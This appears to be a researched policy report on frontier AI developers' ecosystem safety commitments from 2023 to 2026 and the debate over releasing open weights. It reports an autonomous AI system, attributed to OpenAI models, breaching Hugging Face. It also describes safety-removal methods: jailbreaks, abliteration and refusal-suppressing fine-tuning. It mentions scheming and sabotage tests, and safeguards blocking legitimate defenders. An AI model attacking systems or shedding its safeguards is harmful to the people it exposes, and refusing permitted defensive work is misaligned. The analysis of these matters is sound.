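# Safety commitments of frontier AI developers to the wider ecosystem: open-weight models, shared benchmarks, access and training

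## What developers promise beyond their own models

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Since 2023, frontier developers have signed public promises about safety, usually at the invitation of a government. Most of these promises cover how a company will test its own models, protect them from theft and decide whether to release them. Others concern the wider AI field, such as promises to publish safety tools, agree on common tests with competitors, give outside researchers access to the company's models, or pay for training.

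An own-model commitment is a developer's promise about how it will test, secure or deploy its own models. An ecosystem-level commitment is a public promise to improve safety for other developers, users, researchers or the people who defend computer systems. Governments have tended to put both in the same document, and the ecosystem-level commitments have mostly been worded more vaguely.

### Weights, safeguards and benchmarks

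A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Many frontier developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access over the internet, which lets them watch for misuse and cut off a customer.

Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the American company Thinking Machines Lab says anyone can "own, run, and customize" its two Inkling models. It also concedes that a release is irreversible, because a developer cannot recall the copies.

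"Open-source" properly means more than "open-weight", though people often use the terms interchangeably. Software is open-source when anyone may read, use, change and pass on its source code. The strict equivalent for an AI model would include the training code and enough information about the training data for someone else to build a comparable model. Many developers publish the weights and little else. Thinking Machines Lab argues that open weights make a developer's choices "inspectable and revisable". This is true of the model's behavior, which outsiders can test for as long as they like, but less true of the training data, which nobody can simply read off the weights.

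A safeguard is any measure that prevents or detects harmful use of a model. Some safeguards are built into the model, such as training it to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Others are external, such as input and output filters, account monitoring and identity checks. A person who runs an open-weight model on a private machine controls any external safeguards and can also retrain the model itself.

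A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models on harmful behaviour or resistance to misuse. A simple one might contain a thousand requests for help with crimes and use the share of refusals as the score. Red-teaming is less structured, with testers attacking the model in whatever way they can think of and recording what worked.

### Own models and everyone else

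The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which companies signed in 2023, include both promises about the companies' own models and promises that extend beyond them. In one clause, the companies commit to investing in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", which a company can do without anyone outside it acting differently. In another, they commit to supporting initiatives that "foster the education and training of students and workers". A company could make its models perfectly secure and still break this second promise, and it could keep the promise by supporting people who never use its products.

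The signatories also agreed to publish reports on the capabilities and limits of their new models, and to pay outsiders who find flaws in them. Both commitments benefit other people, but they make each company's own models safer or better understood, so it makes sense to count them as own-model commitments. Otherwise nearly every safety measure would count as a commitment to the ecosystem, since a safer product always benefits someone else.

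Even with the rule in place, companies mean at least three different things when they speak of helping the ecosystem.

One kind of promise is to contribute goods that others can use. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, prepared ahead of the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, cites a $10 million AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI credits with helping to develop "AI safety public goods". OpenAI also names itself a founding partner of ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit meant to supply tools for keeping online services safe.

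Developers' commitments to the wider ecosystem also include agreeing on common rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, and Meta and Amazon later joined. The Forum runs the AI Safety Fund and publishes technical best practices. In May 2024 OpenAI joined the steering committee of a coalition that maintains an open standard for recording where a digital image or video came from, a kind of standard that is of little use if only one company follows it.

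The remaining sense is preparing society for more capable models. In its July 2026 post, Thinking Machines Lab asks both "Is the model safe?" and "Is the ecosystem ready?" It describes readiness as layers of defence, in which organisations patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and researchers build tools that let AI models strengthen defences at scale. As an example, it cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. If many people gain such a capability, the damage will depend heavily on how quickly the owners of vulnerable systems repair them, which cannot be measured by testing the model. Thinking Machines Lab wants ecosystem readiness to govern how widely it releases a model.

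A single programme can do more than one of these jobs. OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program pays outside security researchers, whose work may both produce a tool and improve a network's defences. The senses are worth keeping apart because success means something different in each. A shared tool succeeds if other people use it and it works for them. A common rule succeeds if competitors keep it even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Preparation succeeds if less goes wrong once the more capable model arrives, which is much harder to observe, and harder still to credit to any one company.

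### The texts, from 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration negotiated the White House commitments in two rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. No Chinese developer took part.

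Of the eight commitments, the one on information sharing extends furthest beyond a company's own models. Companies agree to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" where they will develop and adopt "shared standards and best practices for frontier AI safety" and can share information about emerging threats and attempts to get around safeguards. They also promise to advance research on AI safety and societal risks, work with industry peers on a framework for telling AI-generated audio and images from human-made ones, and support the education of students and workers.

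The clause on protecting weights is more precise than the clause on education. It includes limiting access to staff whose job requires it, running a programme to detect insider threats and storing the weights in a secure environment, each of which an auditor could check. The education clause contains the words "supporting initiatives" but no indication of which initiatives, for how many people or to what standard, so a company could satisfy it with one sponsored workshop.

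In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral AI among them, along with G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the Middle East, and Naver, Samsung and Zhipu.ai from Asia. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer in that first group, which did not include DeepSeek or Alibaba. The British government keeps the official record, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and had added more organisations to it by February 2025.

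The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit mainly concerned their own models. Each company agreed to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its frontier models. The central promise, as Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* summarises it, was not to develop or deploy a model if the company cannot mitigate the associated risks. The commitments on the wider ecosystem, including information sharing, largely repeated those of 2023. OpenAI nevertheless interpreted its summit promises broadly. In its update on its commitments from Seoul and the earlier Bletchley Park summit, it listed teacher training, its OpenAI Academies for developers and organisations, and the safety fund alongside its own release thresholds.

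In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China published AI Safety Commitments with 17 Chinese signatories, including DeepSeek. These too deal mostly with the signatories' own conduct, such as red-teaming, data security and transparency. American developers did not sign them, so by the end of 2024 most of the leading American and Chinese companies had made similar promises, but in separate documents for different audiences.

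The two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026 concern usage data and multilingual testing more than preventing dangerous behaviour. Their official names are "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage" and "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations" (Nadkarni, 2026, *Notes from Asia-Pacific region*). Under the first, companies analyse how people use their systems and publish anonymised totals, so that policymakers and researchers can study the effect on jobs, skills and productivity (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Under the second, they strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultural settings, especially in the Global South.

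Nolan describes the signatories only as Indian companies alongside global frontier developers. The usage promise clearly serves the wider ecosystem, since the data are useful mainly to people outside the company. Under the evaluation promise, a company that tests its own model in Tamil improves that model, but it helps others only if it also publishes the test. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, objected that child safety, national security and loss of control had come up constantly in the corridors but were missing from the official outcome.

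On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) interprets it as a path towards a standard of self-regulation. The six companies are all American, and they do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which had signed at Seoul.

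The accord is almost wholly an own-model text. Its premise, in the wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces, is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Four layers of control follow:

- monitoring of models during training and deployment, including checks that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
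- an internal team that verifies that the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

In one clause, the signatories agree to meet to work out common standards and good practice for making their systems safer. The clause still covers only their own systems, though anyone can use a standard once it is public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not settle on a common auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits after quite different examinations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

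Six weeks later, on 9 November, President Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris call for AI safety and security. Governments have published different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. It also lists four civil society signatories, including LawZero, the organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Dutch copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits Sakana AI. Canada's page notes that the statement is open to new endorsements, which probably explains the extra countries but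 not the missing company. The wording also differs slightly. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian copy does not.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. Nvidia and xAI did not sign either. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore the only companies that signed both texts of autumn 2026.

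Of these documents, the Paris call goes furthest beyond the signatories' own models. Governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create "a publicly accessible shared repository". They also commit to share information and to give early warning of serious incidents.

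The commitments are worded more weakly as the text becomes more concrete. The repository "could encompass" red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. The signatories see value in "exploring whether" a mechanism for international cooperation would help. On open-weight models, developers "acknowledge" the risk that people remove or circumvent safeguards, including through "abliteration", a technique that edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. They also acknowledge the importance of addressing that risk while keeping the benefits of open-weight development, but they commit to no specific action. The firmest language covers the developers' own models, for which they commit to disclose capabilities and known risks and to build shutdown mechanisms. The French group CeSIA complained that the call is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared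 risk limits, meaning no agreed level of danger at which every signatory would have to stop.

### Deadlines, quantities and reports

A promise is much easier to check when it includes a date, a number or a duty to report. The table lists the contents of the five texts that governments hosted or negotiated.

| Text | Deadline or term | Quantity | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None; meant to last until regulation covers the same issues | None | Public report on each significant new model in scope |
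| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Safety framework due by the February 2025 summit in France | None | Publication of the framework |
| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | None reported | None reported | Publication of aggregated usage data |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None in the published terms | None beyond the four layers of control | To a committee of the company's own board |
| Paris call, November 2026 | None | None | Publication of non-sensitive evaluation findings |

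The only fixed date is for the safety frameworks promised in Seoul, which cover developers' own models. The New Delhi and Paris texts include ecosystem-level duties to publish, but neither specifies when, how often or in how much detail. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French presidency's communiqué on the Paris call. BetaKit described enforcement of the call as unclear, and Nadkarni reports the same doubt about New Delhi's voluntary initiatives, which are not backed by a binding instrument.

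Voluntary promises can include a deadline. When the White House (2025) announced its Pledge to America's Youth, more than 60 organisations promised to provide funding, teaching materials, technology or mentorship for AI education "over the next four years". The pledge is broad enough that a donation of software would count, but its end date means anyone can ask in 2029 what each signatory provided.

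Nobody had set terms for what OpenAI's update should report. The update is a useful inventory, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing it, but the ecosystem-level entries are almost all activities: OpenAI joined a committee, launched academies, founded a partnership and funded researchers. The only sum included is the $10 million safety fund, which is the Forum's money and not OpenAI's alone. The update does not include how many people went through the academies or how many organisations adopted a tool. Researchers scoring companies on compliance can at least check whether a safety framework exists, but they have hardly anything to score in a promise to "support initiatives".

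### Who pays and who gains

Economists expect companies, if left alone, to provide too few public goods, and a published safety tool or test suite is close to being one. One developer's use of it does not leave less for others, and the publisher cannot exclude those who did not pay. Thinking Machines Lab applies the term "public good" to safe open-weight models, and OpenAI applies it to the products of the safety fund.

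A shared test suite can be worth building for developers as a group but not for any one of them alone. Suppose it costs *c* to build and is worth *b* to each of *n* developers. The group gains if *n* × *b* is greater than *c*, but a company that pays the whole bill gains only if *b* is greater than *c*. In a hypothetical case, a suite costs $12 million and is worth $3 million to each of six developers. Together they get $18 million in benefits for $12 million. A developer that pays for the suite alone loses $9 million, while its five competitors each get $3 million in benefits for free.

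If all six split the cost, each pays $2 million and comes out $1 million ahead. But each would come out $3 million ahead if the other five paid and it did not. A public promise is one way around this, because a company that drops out risks its reputation, and the others have some assurance that they will not be paying alone. Companies make conditional commitments for the same reason, binding themselves only if their competitors do likewise. The calculation also leaves out everyone who is not a developer. A hospital that a criminal attacks with the help of an AI model would also have benefited from better tests, but developers do not bear its losses unless a court or a legislature makes them.

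By this reasoning, ecosystem-level promises are needed because they run against the signatory's immediate interest. Yet much of the doubt about them arises because many of them suit the signatory rather well. Signatories openly acknowledge this in the official texts. In the 2023 commitments, the companies call red-teaming "essential for building successful products". In the 2026 accord, they aim to build "trust with customers and the public". The Paris signatories want independent evaluation partly to "enable wider adoption".

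Promises to the wider ecosystem can also benefit the companies that make them. Under the New Delhi promise on languages, better testing in Indian languages protects people whom English-only safeguards serve badly, and it improves the product in a market these companies are trying to win. Nolan reports that at the time of the summit, Anthropic was opening an office in Bengaluru and India had become its second-largest market, while OpenAI had agreed to be the first customer of an Indian company's new data centre business. Thinking Machines Lab gives away the weights of Inkling and sells Tinker, a service for customising open-weight models. An academy that teaches people to use AI tools may make them more careful users and very likely also turns them into customers.

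A commercial motive doesn't make a promise insincere, and a company is less likely to cancel a programme that earns it money. But the motive does make it harder to tell what the promise achieved. If a developer would have tested its model in Hindi anyway, in order to sell it in India, the tests are useful but the promise achieved very little. A commitment's additional effect is the part of the outcome that would not have happened without it. Estimating that effect requires knowing what the company already planned to do, which none of the texts from 2023 to 2026 obliges a signatory to disclose.

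## Releasing the weights of general-purpose models

A developer that publishes a test suite or pays for a training course risks little beyond the money. Publishing the weights of a capable general-purpose model is riskier, because the same file that helps others can also enable harm. Many companies nevertheless present releasing weights as a way to make AI safer. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations made that case in an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

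### The safety case and its objections

The signatories expect outsiders to find flaws that a developer misses. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, and the developer cannot choose who does. For example, the Beijing company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, so it did not need access to Z.ai's service.

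When someone finds a flaw in a closed model, the developer can fix the one copy that all its customers use, but old copies of an open-weight model stay in circulation. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* draws this contrast using two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in them, meaning prompts that get round a model's refusals on many topics, but the developers can patch both models.

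Researchers also want weights for experiments they cannot run through a paid API, such as examining a model's internal calculations or retraining it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some of its safety research needs such access. But anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals a developer has trained into the model, often easily.

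Running a model on private hardware appeals to people who defend computer systems because their data stays in the building and no supplier can change or withdraw the model during an emergency. But criminals get the same privacy, and the developer can no longer watch for misuse or cut anyone off.

The letter's signatories also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology in the hands of a few suppliers. Thinking Machines Lab adds that if expertise is concentrated in a few laboratories, everyone else becomes less able to understand or govern AI. The concern about power is fair, but open weights spread power only among those who can run them. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), even the compressed version of its larger model needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than an ordinary office computer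 has.

Most of the disagreement is about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capable model that everyone can have. The signatories say that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that such a model seems at least as likely to favour attackers. He worries, for example, that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence such as a vaccine would take years to make and distribute.

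In cybersecurity the balance is less lopsided, because a model that finds a vulnerability can also help to fix it. But a fix protects people only once they install it, and Mozilla's fixes for its Firefox browser become public before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (29 October 2026) summarised an experiment in which GLM-5.3, Z.ai's later model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with that ability can exploit the days between publication and installation, while a defender with the same model still has to wait for the update. So the balance probably differs by field, and within cybersecurity it depends heavily on how fast people install updates.

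### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

The best-known evidence on the defenders' side comes from an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system used a malicious dataset to get into part of the company's production infrastructure, then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The attacker's log contained more than 17,000 events, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

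The security team wanted to use AI models to read the log, rebuild the timeline, list the affected credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It first sent the material to frontier models through commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, both from Anthropic. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours work that would usually take days. None of the credentials in the log left the company's systems.

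At the time, Hugging Face did not know which model had driven the attack. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said that its own models had driven it, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The attack therefore ran on closed models, while the investigators used an open one.

This case shows that safeguards on closed models can lock out a legitimate defender during an emergency, and that an open-weight model was good enough to do the job instead. A single case can't show how often that happens, or how often criminals use open-weight models without anyone reporting it. Nobody knows how the investigation would have gone without GLM-5.2. Human analysts might have needed a few more days, or a provider might have lifted the block when asked.

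Hugging Face is also an unusual victim because it has the hardware and staff to run a large model at short notice, and its business depends on open models. It advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident, and stated that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Vetted access to closed models, where the provider checks who the user is, could solve the lockout, but the victim would still have to send the log outside the company.

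GLM-5.2 was useful to the investigators partly because it did not refuse the work. In CAISI's tests, it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working exploits. An attacker would benefit from this just as much. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told reporters that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, since a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. The Next Web reports both views.

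### The July 2026 letter

The signatories wrote to Washington just after a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, had come close to the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers that it accused of "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the letter as a response to this.

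The letter contains requests to policymakers but no promises by the companies. The signatories ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no premature restrictions on open models. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. They defend distillation as a normal technique but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

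Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, IBM and Hugging Face were among the first to sign. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX followed, and so did Amazon Web Services, according to Capital Brief. None of them promised to release anything, so Google and OpenAI could sign while keeping their best models closed. Opposing a ban also requires much less of a company than contributing code and research. Shivam points out in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that neither Google nor OpenAI joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that Nvidia launched three days later to share security tools.

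Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign. Some people in the industry took this as support for a ban. Amodei denied this in his reply and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control. He rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders.

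He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese open models would not address the danger, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also thinks it makes little difference whether an authoritarian government publishes the weights of its models, since its most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret for its army. He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks that is possible for biological weapons, which threaten China too.

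Both sides of this argument have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and the White House has accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. The Next Web judged Amodei's position coherent and also "extremely convenient". These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims. Pre-release testing could partly check the claim about attackers and defenders, but existing US testing does not yet do so. A voluntary White House framework covers the cyber risks of certain closed models but reportedly no open ones so far.

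### How Thinking Machines Lab decided on Inkling

Without a legal test, each developer decides for itself whether to release a model's weights. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and the smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July, and explained its reasoning the next day.

Neither model was among the most capable of its time, so the company first compared them with existing open-weight models and asked whether releasing their weights would add material risk beyond what those models already posed. This is a test of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. The company also considered whether its models might make an existing harmful capability easier to use, because they handle images and sound, are easy to customise or are more accessible.

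It then tested both models internally on three tracks. The first measured what the models know about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offensive hacking, and whether they can apply it in realistic settings. The second covered ordinary misuse, including tasks where the model operates software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The results on all three tracks were in line with those of other open-weight models.

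Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling before release, each with its own subject:

- Scale AI looked for general violations of the company's rules.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including on suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when it was under test.

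The company also ran a worst-case study in which it fine-tuned the models (trained them further) to estimate what they could do if misused. The model card mentions variants with their refusals suppressed. The company concluded from all of this that release was "not likely to add material risk" beyond existing open-weight models.

Thinking Machines' policy for the future is to widen access in stages, for example by monitoring use on its own servers or giving access to vetted defenders, and to open further only when the evidence supports it. Inkling did not go through such stages in public, since anyone could download its weights from the day of its release. Later models may not be open at all, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

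This process is more careful than the one many open-weight models get, and the company deserves credit for describing it. Outsiders still can't check the conclusion from the model card, which gives no figure for how much extra risk would count as "material" and no scores from the variants without refusals. The safety scores in the card measure refusals. On the adversarial part of a benchmark called FORTRESS, Inkling scored 78.0%, against 96.0% for the closed model Claude Fable 5. On the harmless part, Inkling scored 95.9% and Fable only 55.1%, which is consistent with Hugging Face's trouble in getting Fable to read its log. These scores describe the version of Inkling that the developer published, and an attacker can modify an open-weight model before running it.

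### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had dealt with this problem a year earlier, before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers had mostly reported refusal rates for previous open-weight releases. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that measuring refusals tests the wrong model, because a determined attacker will alter the released model first. So the OpenAI team tried, as an attacker would, to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity.

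The team assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. It nearly eliminated the model's refusals of unsafe prompts, with little loss of ability. For biology, it trained the model to use a web browser and answer expert-level questions, including some about mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, it used 264 practice challenges like those in hacking competitions. It reserved the professional-level challenges for the final test, along with simulated networks that the model had to break into step by step.

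The team compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with the best open-weight models of the day, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" danger level. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. On four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the DeepSeek model with a browser. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

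The cybersecurity training had almost no effect. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to reach a 75% success rate. The model usually failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked hacking skills.

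Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability of open models but did not substantially advance it, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. They did not give the competing open models the same hostile training, so they probably underrated them and overstated what gpt-oss added. However, their training sets were small and their tools simple, so an attacker with better ones might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Attackers could also use improved techniques later, because the weights will still be available.

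OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab reasoned similarly, and each judged its own release. They differed mainly in what they published. OpenAI gave its scores with margins of error, so readers can examine them and disagree with its conclusion. Thinking Machines Lab provided more detail about who tested the model and on what subjects.

### Many small steps

It makes sense for one developer to consider marginal risk, because withholding a model prevents very little if people can already download an equally dangerous one. This reasoning becomes a problem when every developer uses it and compares its own model with the latest release.

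Suppose that a determined amateur using today's best open-weight model has a 4% chance of completing some harmful project. Developers agree that a rise of less than 3 percentage points is not material. Ten models are then released one after another, and each raises the chance by 2 points. Every developer can truthfully report that its release added no material risk, but after the tenth release the chance is 24%. If 500 people attempt the project each year, annual successes rise from 20 to 120.

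| Rule (invented numbers) | Where it stops |
|---|---|
| Add less than 3 points to the latest model | Never; 24% after ten releases |
| Add less than 3 points to the original 4% | The second release, at 8% |
| Stay at or below 10% in total | The fourth release, at 12% |

Measurement error makes this worse. Wallace and colleagues warn that some of their results have confidence intervals several percentage points wide. A test that is accurate to within 3 points cannot reliably detect a 2-point difference, so each of the ten developers might sincerely report no change.

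They also urge developers to consider absolute risk, in case a series of releases raises the risk from open models to a high or critical level without any clear jump. Thinking Machines Lab likewise calls it "important but not sufficient" that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability. An absolute limit is harder to agree on, because someone has to decide how much danger is too much, but it is the only rule in the table that does not depend on which model came out first. Amodei's proposal to test every sufficiently capable model would have little effect on open releases without such a limit.

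The marginal test also lets the least careful developer set the standard for the rest. In Inkling's model card, GLM-5.2, which was released a month before Inkling, beats it on all three coding tests. Thinking Machines Lab could therefore reasonably say that Inkling added little to what was already available, regardless of what checks, if any, Z.ai had run on GLM-5.2.

### What Chinese developers test and document

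Chinese companies make most of the capable open-weight models, so their testing matters to anyone who uses existing models as a baseline. Z.ai published coding results for GLM-5.2 and claimed that the model ranked between two of Anthropic's recent models. CAISI found that Z.ai had reported nothing on cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking (attacks that trick a model into working for someone else). The Next Web notes that Z.ai also published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. When the company signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu, it promised to publish one.

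CAISI's tests provided some of the missing information. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used public jailbreaks, and no publicly known hijacking attack worked on it. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often than American ones. SaferAI, however, found that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was set. The two findings on hacking are compatible because CAISI's malicious requests stated a harmful purpose, and the model complied every time CAISI gave it practical exploit tasks without one.

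One company's record does not represent every developer in its country. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, Thinking Machines Lab measured 71.3% for GLM-5.2, 65.6% for Kimi K2.6 and 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 77.6% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra. The spread among the Chinese models is much larger than the gap between the best of them and the American model. However, these scores come from a competitor, and they don't show what Moonshot or DeepSeek tested before release.

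Some Chinese researchers study severe risks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites a technical report on frontier risks by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a research institute. But Graham Webster of Stanford told reporters that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology. A company can therefore test its model thoroughly for the Chinese authorities and still have no figures on the risks that concern CAISI.

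### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models have consistently been the most capable, so defenders get some warning. Open models will probably be able to do later what closed models can do today, but without the developer's monitoring. AISI calls this delay a preparation time, and several groups measured it in 2026.

| Measured by | Capability | Open model | Gap behind closed models |
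|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Individual hacking skills | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

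The two CAISI figures are based on the release dates of the closed models CAISI judged similar, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Epoch AI's general figure comes from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap on that index was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. By AISI's tests, the gap in hacking narrowed from the 6 to 10 months measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's general estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, and its latest figure for hacking is near the top of AISI's range. These groups use different tests and compare against different closed models, so differences of a month or two between their estimates mean little.

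Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number hides which capabilities the models have, and CAISI's scores support him. On GPQA Diamond, a public test of graduate-level science, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Developers can train towards a public test, even unintentionally, so private tests are probably the better guide to capability.

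The measured gap also covers only past models. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will make similar jumps. In CAISI's July report, GLM-5.2 was still far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit development, scoring 21.4% against 57.2%.

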